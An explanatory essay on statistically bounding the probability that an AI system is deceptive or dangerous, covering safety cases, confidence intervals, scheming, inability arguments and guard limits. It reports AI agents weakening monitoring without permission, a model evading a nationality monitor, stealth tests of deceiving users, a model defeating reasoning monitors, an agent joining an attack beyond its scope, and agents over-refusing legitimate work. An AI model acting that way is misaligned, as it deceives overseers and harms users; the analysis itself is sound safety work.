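# Bounding the Probability That an AI System Is Deceptive or Dangerous

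## What a probability claim about an AI system's safety means

Before a company releases an AI system, it usually tests the system for dangerous behaviour, such as helping someone build a weapon, leaking private data or misleading the people who run it. The company publishes some of the results, and customers and regulators rely on them. But tests cover only a small part of what a system will encounter in use, so a system that passes still has some chance of being dangerous. Bounding that chance means giving a number it does not exceed, along with the evidence and assumptions behind that number. Engineers have long made such claims about aircraft and nuclear plants. The practice is new for AI systems, and people often use "probability" and "confidence" for largely unrelated quantities.

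### Dangerous classes, certificates and safety cases

A dangerous class is the set of all systems that have a particular dangerous property, such as leaking passwords in at least 1 task in 10,000 or pursuing a hidden goal. A certificate is a written claim that a given system is outside one such class, together with the claim's probability, evidence and assumptions.

Some researchers use "certificate" in a stricter technical sense. In *GenOS* (2026), which deals with AI systems that write code, a certificate accompanies any proposal to swap one model, prompt or tool for another. It lists an error bound for each stage of the pipeline and a single figure for the chance that the statistics behind those bounds are wrong. It also labels each check that guards a permanent change as sound, as wrongly accepting at most a stated share of the time, or as "explicitly unsupported". The last label is worth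 copying because it lets readers tell a gap in the evidence from a small risk.

A safety case is broader than a certificate. It may use several certificates, and it may also rely on measures outside the system, such as monitoring or restricted access. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has adopted the UK AI Safety Institute's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The idea comes from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, make the definition quantitative. They ask the developer first to replace the vague word "catastrophe" with concrete outcomes, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leaving the company's server. The developer then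 estimates the probability that its AI systems will cause a catastrophe during a fixed deployment window, and the estimate has to fall below a threshold, for example 0.1%.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the processes the company has introduced. In September 2026, OpenAI had called them "an aspirational north star" and conceded that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

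### A coding agent with two claims

In an invented example, a company wants to run a coding agent on 10 million tasks a year. The agent is an AI system that writes and edits software with little supervision, and it can see the credentials (passwords and access keys) for the company's other systems. The company wants a certificate for each of two claims.

The narrow claim is that the agent does not send credentials outside the company. Tests cannot show that the agent never does this, so the company states the claim as a rate. The dangerous class contains every agent that sends a credential to an outside address in at least 1 in 10,000 tasks, on the company's usual mix of tasks. The broad claim is that the agent does not pursue a hidden goal. For this claim, the dangerous class contains every agent that pursues one, whatever the goal is and whether or not the agent has acted on it yet.

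### Three probabilities

The narrow claim contains an event rate, which is how often a harmful event occurs under a stated distribution of inputs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that this rate, unlike size, is not a property of the model itself. The measured rate depends on the model, but also on how the testers try to provoke the harm, how they score the outputs, which adversary they have in mind and how they sample. Changing any of those changes the measured rate, even if the model stays the same. An agent that leaks credentials in 1 ordinary task in a million might leak them in 1 task in 50 when outsiders plant instructions in the files it reads. Both figures (again invented) would be correct, but they are hard to interpret without knowing which distribution each one describes.

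An event rate also has to be multiplied by the number of sessions to show how many events to expect. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe "monitor evasion", in which the agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission, in 1.9% of the real coding-agent sessions in a public dataset. At that rate, 10 million sessions a year would produce 190,000 such cases. The narrow claim's limit is much lower, at 1 in 10,000, but an agent at that limit would still leak credentials 1,000 times a year. Few companies would call an agent just inside the limit safe, even though it would earn the certificate.

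The false certification probability is a property of the test procedure. It is how often the procedure would pass a system in the dangerous class. Suppose an auditor gives the coding agent 30,000 tasks, drawn at random from the usual mix, and certifies it only if it leaks nothing. An agent that leaks in 1 task in 10,000 has a 0.9999 probability of completing any one task without a leak, and a probability of 0.9999^30,000, or about 5%, of completing them all without one. Agents that leak more often are less likely to pass, so a dangerous agent would pass at most about 5% of the time. This is what the auditor means by "95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000".

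The posterior probability is how strongly someone should believe, after seeing the evidence, that this system is in the class. It depends on the test result and on a prior, the degree of belief held before the test.

Event rate and class membership are easy to run together, because both can yield the same chance of failure on the next task. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, separated them for aircraft software. Let $p$ be the probability that the software has no relevant fault at all, and $q$ the chance that it fails on a random demand if it does have one. The chance of failure on the next demand is then $(1-p)\,q$, while the chance of getting through $n$ independent demands without a failure is

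$$p + (1-p)(1-q)^n.$$

The first term does not shrink as $n$ grows. Two hypothetical coding agents show why this matters. The company is 99% sure that agent A has no leak fault, but if A does have one, it leaks in 1 task in 10,000. Agent B certainly has a fault and leaks in 1 task in a million. Both agents have a one-in-a-million chance of a leak on the next task and an expected 10 leaks over the year. Yet A has a 99% chance of finishing the year with no leaks and a 1% chance of about 1,000, whereas B's chance of finishing with none is about 1 in 22,000. A buyer who is given only the per-task probability cannot distinguish the two agents.

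A single sentence can contain two of these probabilities, as in "we are 90% sure that the agent leaks in fewer than 1 task in 10,000". Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and whose past predictions of sunshine came true 19 times out of 20, or 95% of the time. The 95% measures the reliability of her forecasting and is separate from what she forecasts. They also note that a developer can trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it, making a very strong claim with low confidence or a weaker claim with higher confidence. The comparison makes developers' confidence look somewhat better founded than it is, because the forecaster's 95% comes from a long record of forecasts that she could check the next day, and a developer certifying a new kind of system has no such record.

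### Why 95% confidence is not a 95% probability of safety

Suppose the auditor applies the same procedure to 1,000 coding agents from different companies. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume every agent either never leaks or leaks in exactly 1 task in 10,000. The table shows two invented industries, one in which most agents are safe and one in which hardly any are.

| | Mostly safe industry | Mostly dangerous industry |
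|---|---|---|
| Dangerous agents among the 1,000 | 100 | 980 |
| Dangerous agents that pass (5%) | 5 | 49 |
| Safe agents that pass (all) | 900 | 20 |
| Share of certified agents that are dangerous | 0.6% | 71% |

The test is the same in both columns, and every certified agent comes with the same true statement that we can be 95% confident its rate is below 1 in 10,000. Yet a certified agent is almost surely outside the dangerous class in one industry and probably inside it in the other. The 5% is the share of dangerous agents that pass the test. The buyer wants to know the share of passing agents that are dangerous, which nobody can calculate without knowing how common dangerous agents were before testing.

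A confidence level is not the probability that a particular computed interval contains the true value, and statisticians have known this since Jerzy Neyman introduced confidence intervals. Neyman considered whether it was, and answered "obviously in the negative". When he introduced the method, his colleague Bowley remarked that he was "not at all sure that the 'confidence' is not a 'confidence trick'". Bowley thought the data left two possibilities, that something improbable had happened or that the true value lay within the limits, and that weighing them required a prior. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) recounts this history and adds a deliberately silly example. A procedure draws two numbers at random from a population. If the first is larger, it reports that the population's average lies somewhere among all real numbers;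 otherwise, it reports an empty interval. The procedure is right exactly half the time, so it has 50% confidence, but anyone who sees the reported interval knows whether it is right.

The mistake is still common. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found it in every population that researchers had studied, including experienced, well-educated people. A regulator should therefore expect some readers of any certificate to make this mistake.

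*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* stresses that the 95% also holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct. In the example, the auditor assumed that the 30,000 tasks resemble next year's tasks, that they are independent and that the auditor notices every leak. Graders and other detectors do miss things, and their errors change the calculation. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for building safety arguments, separates doubt about sampling from doubt about the statistical model. More tests reduce only the doubt about sampling, so the argument has to address separately whether the model is valid and fits the case.

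### Strategic deception and scheming

Deception is harder to recognise than the harmful event discussed so far, an agent sending a credential to an outside address. Someone can search the agent's network traffic for the credential, and two people who look at the same log will nearly always agree on whether it was sent.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome. This definition excludes honest errors and hallucinations, the fluent false statements that language models produce without any such aim. The glossary in *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) separately defines "behavioral deception" as misleading outputs that arise from training or statistical regularities and serve no goal.

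Smith and colleagues use a scale from research on animals to show what the definition requires. A stick insect misleads predators merely by its shape. An opossum that plays dead is responding to a threat, but by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe, and would play differently if she thought the opponent had seen her cards. Only the poker player's behaviour is strategic deception. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice is probably like the opossum, because the name triggers the response and there is no sign that the model aims to make Alice believe something.

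Harder cases fall in between. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself, which makes the decision. The training data rewarded the pair for favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model came to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have been planning to conceal something, or it may have picked up a habit of harsher wording, and the summaries would read the same in either case. Smith and colleagues lean towards habit because the training was so narrow, but say that further investigation would be needed to tell. Such an investigation would vary the circumstances, especially what the model has reason to believe about its audience, and check whether the behaviour changes to match. A claim about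 strategic deception is therefore partly a claim about what the system would have done in situations that did not occur.

One way around this difficulty is to label only conduct. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores real incidents for "deception" by the steps the agent took to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Outsiders can apply this kind of label to a transcript, and a company could state the rate of such incidents in a certificate. But the label cannot establish whether the agent had a goal behind the concealment, or whether an agent with no recorded incidents has one.

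Scheming adds the goal. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, define it as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from those the developers intended. Some earlier writers kept the word for a strategy that a model might follow during training; Balesni and colleagues extend it to the whole life of the system, since a hidden goal might also emerge in use. They split the risk into three factors:

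$$P(\text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{will scheme} \mid \text{can}) \times P(\text{unacceptable outcome} \mid \text{will}).$$

The broad claim about the coding agent concerns the first two factors. The third depends largely on what the agent can reach and who is watching it, so a company with good controls might make a sound safety case for an agent that it could not certify as free of hidden goals. All three factors are degrees of belief about one system, not event rates that could be calculated from a log of tasks. Balesni and colleagues warn that current methods of quantifying them would very likely give miscalibrated results.

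The broad claim also lacks an event to count. A coding agent with a hidden goal might complete all 10 million tasks correctly because good work keeps it running until it has a better opportunity to pursue that goal. The auditor would therefore expect to see the 30,000 clean tasks whether the agent was harmless or waiting for such an opportunity. Anthropic describes the problem as recursive because a model that may be able to undermine its evaluations could sabotage the tests a developer would ordinarily use to find out whether it does so.

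## Choosing a claim narrow enough to support

The two claims about the coding agent are near opposite ends of a range from narrow to broad. The company could replace "no hidden goal" with a narrower claim that tests can support, or it could widen "rarely leaks credentials" to cover more of what worries its customers. Each change to the claim would change the evidence the company needs.

### Six claims from narrow to broad

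The table ranks six claims by how hard they are to support. A counterexample is whatever would show the claim to be false.

| Claim | Counterexample | Who could label it | What the claim assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system rarely gives a harmful output to one particular prompt | A rate above the limit when testers repeat the prompt | A grader with a written rule | The same version and settings in testing and use |
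| It rarely gives a harmful output on a distribution of prompts | A rate above the limit across that distribution | A grader or, for leaks, someone who searches the network log | Test prompts that match real use; a grader who misses little |
| It is unable to do a named harm | One success, by any method | An expert in that harm | Tests that cover every route; testers who draw out the system's full ability |
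| It has a low propensity to misbehave in one deployment | Misconduct above the limit | A reviewer who knows what the user allowed | The same behaviour in tests and in use; a complete list of misconduct |
| It has no hidden goal | Such a goal, even if the system never acts on it | Nobody, from outputs alone | Tests that would expose the goal if it existed |
| It does nothing dangerous on any input | One dangerous response to one input | Anyone who sees it, if they agree on "dangerous" | A proof that covers every input |

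The order is rough, and a claim does not always imply the ones above it. A system that cannot design a virus will not design one in any deployment, so inability implies low propensity for that one harm. The inability claim still ranks as narrower because the propensity claim covers everything the agent might do wrong at the company.

A single bad output refutes only some of these claims. If the coding agent leaks one credential in 30,000 test tasks, its true rate may still be below 1 in 10,000. But one successful attack refutes a claim of inability. Propensity is harder to judge because how an action should be labelled depends on whether it was permitted. Deleting a log file is routine maintenance if the user asked for it, but may be a cover-up otherwise.

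Developers sometimes keep these claims separate. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) claimed separately that its model had a weak ability to deceive on complex tasks and that the model lacked consistent dangerous goals. For each claim, it asked whether deception by the model could have distorted the evidence. A reader who finds the evidence about goals unconvincing can therefore still use the evidence about ability, though Anthropic warned that it lacked high confidence in how well its testers had drawn out the relevant abilities.

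Broader claims are harder to support because they cover more inputs and more kinds of failure, people disagree about what counts as a failure, and they involve some properties that no algorithm can decide in general.

### Adding up the failure modes

Suppose the company lists 20 ways the coding agent could do damage, such as leaking credentials, deleting backups or switching off a security check. For each of these failure modes, an auditor shows that it occurs in at most 1 in 1,000 tasks. The union bound, a basic rule of probability, states that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate chances:

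$$P(F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_{20}) \le P(F_1) + \dots + P(F_{20}) \le 20 \times \frac{1}{1000} = \frac{1}{50}.$$

If each of the 20 results limits one failure mode to 1 in 1,000 tasks, the combined limit is 1 in 50, which allows 200,000 failed tasks in a year of 10 million (all invented figures). This limit holds however the failures are related. If all 20 modes always occurred in the same tasks, the combined rate would be at most 1 in 1,000. If they were independent and each occurred at its limit, the combined rate would be 1.98%, just below the 2% limit. An auditor who doesn't know how the failures are related has to quote 1 in 50. To promise 1 in 1,000 overall, the auditor could show that each mode occurs in at most 1 in 20,000 tasks, which takes about 20 times as many clean tests per mode.

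Confidence shrinks in the same way. If the procedure behind each limit is wrong up to 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of the 20 limits is wrong could be as high as 20 × 5%, or 100%, so the auditor has no guarantee that all 20 hold. To have 95% confidence in the whole set, the auditor needs 99.75% confidence in each limit.

An auditor can avoid much of this problem by checking for all 20 modes on the same random tasks and counting a task as failed if any of them occurs. A single limit then covers the whole list. But the graders have to recognise every mode in any transcript, and some modes need conditions so unusual that random tasks would rarely produce them. Auditors build special tests for those modes and must again add up separate results.

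Neither method covers a 21st mode that nobody thought of. Its probability adds to the total, and tests of the other 20 don't limit it. Balesni and colleagues recommend involving varied experts and updating the list as research advances, but concede that there is no agreed way to ensure such a list is complete.

### Arguing that a system is unable to cause harm

A developer who can't list every failure mode may still find an ability that all of them require. If the system lacks that ability, it can't fail in any of those ways, including the ones the developer didn't list.

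Balesni and colleagues apply this idea to two of the factors in their formula for scheming: whether the system can scheme, and whether scheming would lead to an unacceptable outcome. A *scheming inability* argument is that the system cannot do the reasoning that scheming requires. A *harm inability* argument is that the system could not cause an unacceptable outcome even if it schemed and nobody tried to stop it.

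This reasoning has two parts. Given a goal and a strong incentive to scheme, the system has to recognise that someone with opposing goals oversees it, then respond by temporarily playing along, evading or disabling the oversight, or trying to change the overseer's goals. Balesni and colleagues also distinguish reasoning that is visible in the system's outputs from reasoning that is disguised there and reasoning that produces no output. A monitor that reads the outputs can catch visible reasoning and may miss disguised reasoning, but it cannot catch reasoning that stays inside the model.

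To test whether a system is unable to cause a given harm, evaluators list the abilities the harm depends on, write tasks for each, run them, and combine the results into an overall judgement. In practice they often leave some of these steps implicit. A finding of inability holds only if the list is complete, the tasks cover it, the tasks are realistic enough to predict behaviour in use, and the evaluators got close to the system's best performance. The last condition fails if the system deliberately underperforms.

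A scheming inability argument needs the further assumption that a system unable to scheme could not cause the same harms in some other way. For example, a person could train a model to insert security holes into code under certain conditions, and the model would do so without any plan of its own. Balesni and colleagues suggest supporting this assumption with evidence that nobody has tampered with the training data, or that other controls would catch the behaviour.

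A harm inability argument can be limited to one setting. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a model that might be superhumanly persuasive but unable to use that skill when its only job is to sort items into categories. The argument fails for the coding agent, which can leak credentials because it can read them and send data over the network. The company could make the argument only by removing one of those abilities, for example by running the agent on machines with no outside connection. If the agent needs both to do its work, the company can only make a claim about how often it leaks credentials.

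#### The tests on 2025 models

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind worked out a safety case based on scheming inability. They argue that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both basic situational awareness, meaning a working grasp of its own circumstances, and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. They base the stealth requirement on an analogy with human employees, since ordinary oversight, such as code review and security monitoring, has stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging their companies.

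In one of the five stealth challenges, a model working as a personal assistant had to make its user miss a meeting and then hide the evidence. In another, it had to advise a person on a hiring decision while secretly steering them towards the weaker candidate. The 11 situational-awareness challenges put the model on a simulated computer where some obstacle blocked its task. For example, a tool it needed might be disabled, and the model had to discover this and change its own configuration file.

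No single model passed more than 2 of the 5 stealth challenges or 3 of the 11 situational-awareness challenges. The models tested included Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, all from 2025 or earlier. The safety case fails only if a model passes at least 4 stealth challenges and at least 9 situational-awareness challenges, so these models were well below both thresholds. The results table also marks a third stealth challenge as passed, by Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which failed the other three it attempted. Even counting that one, the models together passed only 3 stealth challenges.

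The hiring result was the most worrying. People who had no assistant, or an honest one, almost always chose the better candidate. When the assistant was a human researcher secretly working against them, they chose the worse candidate about 35% of the time. With two Gemini models in that role, the figures were about 46% and 56%, though the increase over the human rate was not statistically significant. Phuong and colleagues attributed the result to how easy it is to influence people under time pressure, and found no sophisticated strategy in the transcripts.

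The strength of these results as evidence of inability depends on how the tests were scored and run. The safety case refers to the top 5% of humans, but only 5 people attempted some of the challenges, so a model passed by beating the better half of them. This standard is easier to meet, which errs on the side of caution, but it is noisy with so few people. The testers tuned their prompts for the Gemini models and reused them on the other models, and they took no measures against deliberate underperformance. Success also rose dramatically when they told the models about the relevant configuration settings, so a company that describes those settings in its own instructions might give the models the awareness they appeared to lack.

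#### Newer models

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gave similar figures that November: 3 of 11 situational-awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. Google DeepMind added that it had not tied these tests to explicit criteria for accepting risk because the approach was still new. According to thezvi's newsletter post *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google reported that the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made gains on its tests of AI research ability and misalignment, but judged the model too inconsistent to reach the threshold.

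The position had changed by October 2026. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published that April, includes a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. The company wrote in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its newest model, without mitigations, is approaching that level. thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the passage and notes that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive to, although doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. This ability weakens any argument that relies on scheming being visible.

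"Cannot rule out" is a much weaker claim than "has reached", and the 2025 figures still apply to the 2025 models. But a developer that cannot rule out a capability can no longer base a safety case on inability alone. Google now also describes a platform for monitoring its agents and responding to what they do, so part of the argument now depends on what the model could do without being detected and stopped.

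A developer might instead argue that the model can scheme but is not inclined to. Balesni and colleagues judged in 2024 that a safety case could not rest mainly on such arguments, because researchers did not agree on how to make them or whether strong ones were possible. They worry, among other things, about a system that acts on a hidden goal in only about 1 in 10,000 good opportunities. Testers who staged 1,000 such opportunities would see nothing wrong about 90% of the time, even if the system mistook every one for a real opportunity.

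### When people disagree about the label

Even with unlimited tests, the auditor needs to know which results count as failures. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) points out that people use "misaligned" in at least two ways, which makes it a difficult label. Some mean that a system departed from a target fixed in advance, such as its developer's instructions, while others mean that it caused harm. If harm is enough, people can call almost any bad outcome unintended afterwards, and the claim "this system is aligned" becomes a prediction about everything that follows from its use.

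Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. By the standards of the time, its developers would have had good reason to call it aligned. If transformers later caused severe harm, a definition based on consequences would make the system misaligned in retrospect, even though it had not changed. Großmann prefers the approach of negligence law, which judges an act by what people could have known when it happened.

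A team that fixes its target in advance still has to choose that target. Großmann gives the example of an early attempt to remove gender bias from word associations, in which researchers removed the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Most people would probably agree with both decisions, but they are judgements about which associations are stereotypes, and another team could judge differently. Targets also change, partly because people's views may shift as they use AI systems. Some philosophers answer that society could agree on a fair process for choosing principles, even where it can't agree on values. Großmann finds this more plausible than a single correct set of values but replies that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

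An auditor can still certify a specific claim. The auditor has to write the labelling rule before the tests begin, and the probability applies only under that rule. Even a credential leak needs such a rule. If a user tells the agent to send an access key to an outside supplier and it does, one auditor might count this as a leak and another as an authorised transfer, so they could report different rates from the same log.

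### What no algorithm can decide

Some properties are hard to test for even when everyone agrees on the definition. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) studies guards, which are programs that read a language model's prompt and output and either block the output or pass it. A guard is exact if it blocks every output that a policy forbids and passes every output that the policy permits. The paper's main theorem is that an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can correctly determine in finite time, for any output, whether the policy forbids it.

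The theorem has three conditions. The guard must be something a computer can run, the policy must be a fixed set of forbidden strings of text, and the model must be able to produce every finite string. Under these conditions, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given string is forbidden. If such an algorithm exists, the guard can run it. Conversely, if an exact guard exists, we can use it to check any string. We search through prompts and random seeds until the model produces the string, which must happen eventually because the model can produce every finite string. We then give the guard the prompt and the string, and its verdict determines whether the string is forbidden.

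Many policies that judge programs by what they do are undecidable. Suppose the coding agent's guard has to block every program that would ever send a credential out of the company. For any program X, we can write a new program that runs X in isolation and sends a credential if X finishes. The new program is forbidden exactly when X finishes. A guard that judged all such programs correctly could therefore be used to determine whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do. For an undecidable policy, under the theorem's conditions, every guard is wrong about infinitely many outputs, so a guard that blocks every forbidden output must block infinitely many permitted ones.

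Real systems often fall outside these conditions. A model with a maximum output length can produce only finitely many strings, so an exact guard for it exists in principle, though no general algorithm constructs one for every length. Policies that ban a fixed list of phrases are decidable, and so are policies for programs that must stop within a known number of steps.

A monitor can also enforce some policies exactly by watching a program as it runs. If the harm is a specified action, and the monitor can see and stop every action, it only needs to block that one. The company could use such a monitor to block every connection to an address outside an approved list, without predicting what any program will do. It is harder to allow outside connections and block only those that carry a secret, because the monitor then has to judge the content, and an agent could encode a credential to look like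 ordinary data.

#### How much the theorem rules out

Großmann uses related results to argue that certifying alignment across open-ended conditions is generally infeasible. He cites work by Agarwal showing that checking a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for simple neural networks, so no known method is fast in every case. Agarwal also shows that the problem is undecidable for systems that can carry out any computation, and that a finite number of observations generally cannot certify such a property over an unlimited set of inputs. Großmann accepts that these are worst-case results and that developers may be able to solve narrow problems under restricted conditions.

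The argument is strong against the broadest claim in the table, that a system does nothing dangerous on any input, because testers can always have missed a dangerous input. It is much weaker against a claim about a rate because, as Amer and colleagues state, their theorem counts wrong verdicts among all possible strings. It puts no positive lower bound on average error, which is how often a guard is wrong on the outputs it actually receives.

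They show this with a simple construction. For any distribution of outputs and any small error rate, such as 1 in a million, some finite list of outputs accounts for all but that fraction of what the model produces. A guard could store the correct verdict for everything on the list and block everything else. It would never pass a forbidden output, and it would block a permitted one less than once in a million outputs. The construction doesn't help an engineer, because for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can build such a guard from every possible list. But it does show that a guard can have a very low error rate even when no perfect guard exists.

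The lack of a general procedure does not rule out a proof about one system. Amer and colleagues point to operating-system kernels that engineers have formally verified, even though no algorithm can verify every program. "Alignment cannot be certified" is therefore a reasonable claim if it means that no method will work for every system and every input, but it is too strong if it means that nobody can certify anything useful about a particular system.

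Average error is a poor guide when someone chooses inputs to cause a failure. Amer and colleagues show that if an adversary is behind a share $\alpha$ of uses, gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability $\sigma$, and causes a loss of at least $\lambda$ each time, the expected loss per use is at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$, however small the average error in ordinary use. As an invented example, suppose outsiders plant instructions in 1 in 1,000 of the coding agent's tasks and succeed 1 time in 50. Over 10 million tasks, the expected number of leaked credentials is 200. If the trick spreads to 1 task in 10, the expected number rises to 20,000 for the same agent.

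### A template for the claim

No guard can enforce an undecidable policy exactly, so Amer and colleagues recommend replacing "the system never outputs X" with a tolerated error rate, under a stated distribution of use and against a stated adversary. A certificate also needs to define the event, identify the system and set an end date. The table shows these six elements for the coding agent's narrow claim, with invented details.

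| Element | Entry for the coding agent | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A working credential reaches an outside address, according to a search of network traffic | Credentials that the search misses; every other kind of damage |
| System version | One named model with fixed instructions, tools and permissions | Any later version, or the same model with new tools |
| Input distribution | The company's usual mix of tasks, drawn at random from recent logs | New kinds of work; other companies' tasks |
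| Adversary | None beyond what the usual mix already contains | Outsiders who start planting instructions in files |
| Tolerated rate | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks | How much harm each leak does |
| Period | 12 months or 10 million tasks, whichever ends first | Anything after that |

The full claim is: "On our usual mix of tasks, with no new attackers, this version of the agent will send a working credential outside the company in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks over the next 12 months." It is clumsier than "the agent does not leak credentials", but an auditor can test most of it, and a customer can tell when it no longer applies.

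The company could choose differently for each entry. Phuong and colleagues, for example, extend their safety case from the model they tested to its "immediate successors". This avoids testing every small update but assumes that no update brings a sudden jump in ability. A company could also include hostile inputs, but it would then have to describe what the attackers know, what they can change and how many attempts they get.

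Besides other harms and other versions, the table leaves out refusals of legitimate work. An agent could meet the limit by refusing a large share of that work, and the claim would still be true. Amer and colleagues want developers to assess the harm from blocked outputs too, since one might have contained a warning or a remedy that someone needed. The claim also covers only the conditions in the company's logs. If the agent has always worked alone, the logs are little evidence of how it would behave among other agents. Großmann quotes one of the agents in the 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The agent had recognised that the attack was outside its intended scope but continued, explaining "task impossible, peers doing it".

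The narrow claim also does not establish what goals the agent has, and the template cannot be extended to cover them. For "the agent does not pursue a hidden goal", the company could specify the version and the period, but it would have no event to count and so could not set a tolerable rate. It could instead make a claim about conduct that a hidden goal might lead to, such as "the agent weakens monitoring without permission in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks". An auditor could test that claim, and customers would have good reason to want it. But an agent with a hidden goal could satisfy it for the whole 12 months by leaving the monitoring alone.

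## How many failure-free tests a bound requires

To support the claim that the coding agent leaks credentials in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, an auditor has to decide how many tasks to run. The arithmetic is simplest if the grader flags every leak and nothing else, and if the auditor draws test tasks independently from the distribution the agent will face in use. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) derives bounds for language models that grade other models' outputs, and it relies on the same match between testing and use. A change in deployment that alters the distribution requires recomputing the certificate.

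### The bound after a clean test

An agent that leaks in a share $p$ of tasks has a chance of $(1-p)^n$ of completing $n$ independent tasks without a leak. For 95% confidence, the auditor looks for the leak rate at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

An agent with a higher rate would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time, so the auditor can report this $p$ as the upper limit. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3, so for large $n$ the limit is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

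With 30,000 clean tasks, the limit is just under 1 in 10,000, which still allows about 1,000 leaks a year. To lower the limit to one expected leak a year, the auditor needs about 30 million clean tasks, three times as many as the agent does in a year. Even then, an agent at the limit would have a 63% chance of leaking at least once that year.

| Limit on the leak rate | Expected leaks a year at the limit | Clean tasks for 95% confidence | Clean tasks for 99.9% confidence |
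|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 6,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 69,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 3 million | 6.9 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 30 million | 69 million |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% cuts the permitted error by a factor of 50 and takes a little over twice as many tasks. Cutting the leak rate by the same factor takes 50 times as many.

Some authors instead use a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between its two ends. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026), the upper limit after a clean test is therefore $1 - 0.025^{1/n}$, or about $3.7/n$. After 30,000 clean tasks this limit is 1 in 8,100, so the same test would support the company's claim under the one-sided formula but not under this one. A certificate should state which formula the auditor used.

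Even a fairly good agent can also easily fail a test that allows no leaks. An agent that leaks at half the permitted rate would complete 30,000 tasks without a leak only 22% of the time, and one that leaks at a tenth of the permitted rate, 74% of the time. To be reasonably sure of earning its certificate, a company needs an agent much better than the claim requires, or a test that tolerates some failures.

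### When some tests fail

C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published the standard method for such tests in 1934. If the auditor sees $x$ leaks in $n$ tasks, the upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which $x$ or fewer leaks would have had a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x} \binom{n}{k}\, p_U^{\,k}\,(1-p_U)^{n-k} = 0.05.$$

With $x = 0$ only the first term remains, and the equation reduces to the zero-failure bound. A computer solves the other cases.

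| Leaks seen | Upper limit if the auditor ran 30,000 tasks | Leaks a year at that limit | Tasks needed to reach 1 in 10,000 with this many leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 6,300 | 1,600 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 4,800 | 2,100 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,900 | 2,600 | 78,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,800 | 5,700 | 170,000 |

A matching equation gives a lower limit, the rate at which $x$ or more leaks would have been improbable. For one leak in 30,000 tasks, the two-sided 95% interval runs from about 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 5,400. The interval is very wide because one leak provides very little information. The method's true confidence is at least the stated level, which is why *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for its certificates.

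### Several claims, or several versions

Certifying several claims at once takes more tests, because each claim is another chance to be wrong. Each of the company's 20 failure modes needs 99.75% confidence, which raises the number of clean tasks from 30,000 to about 60,000. The same 60,000 tasks can support all 20 claims.

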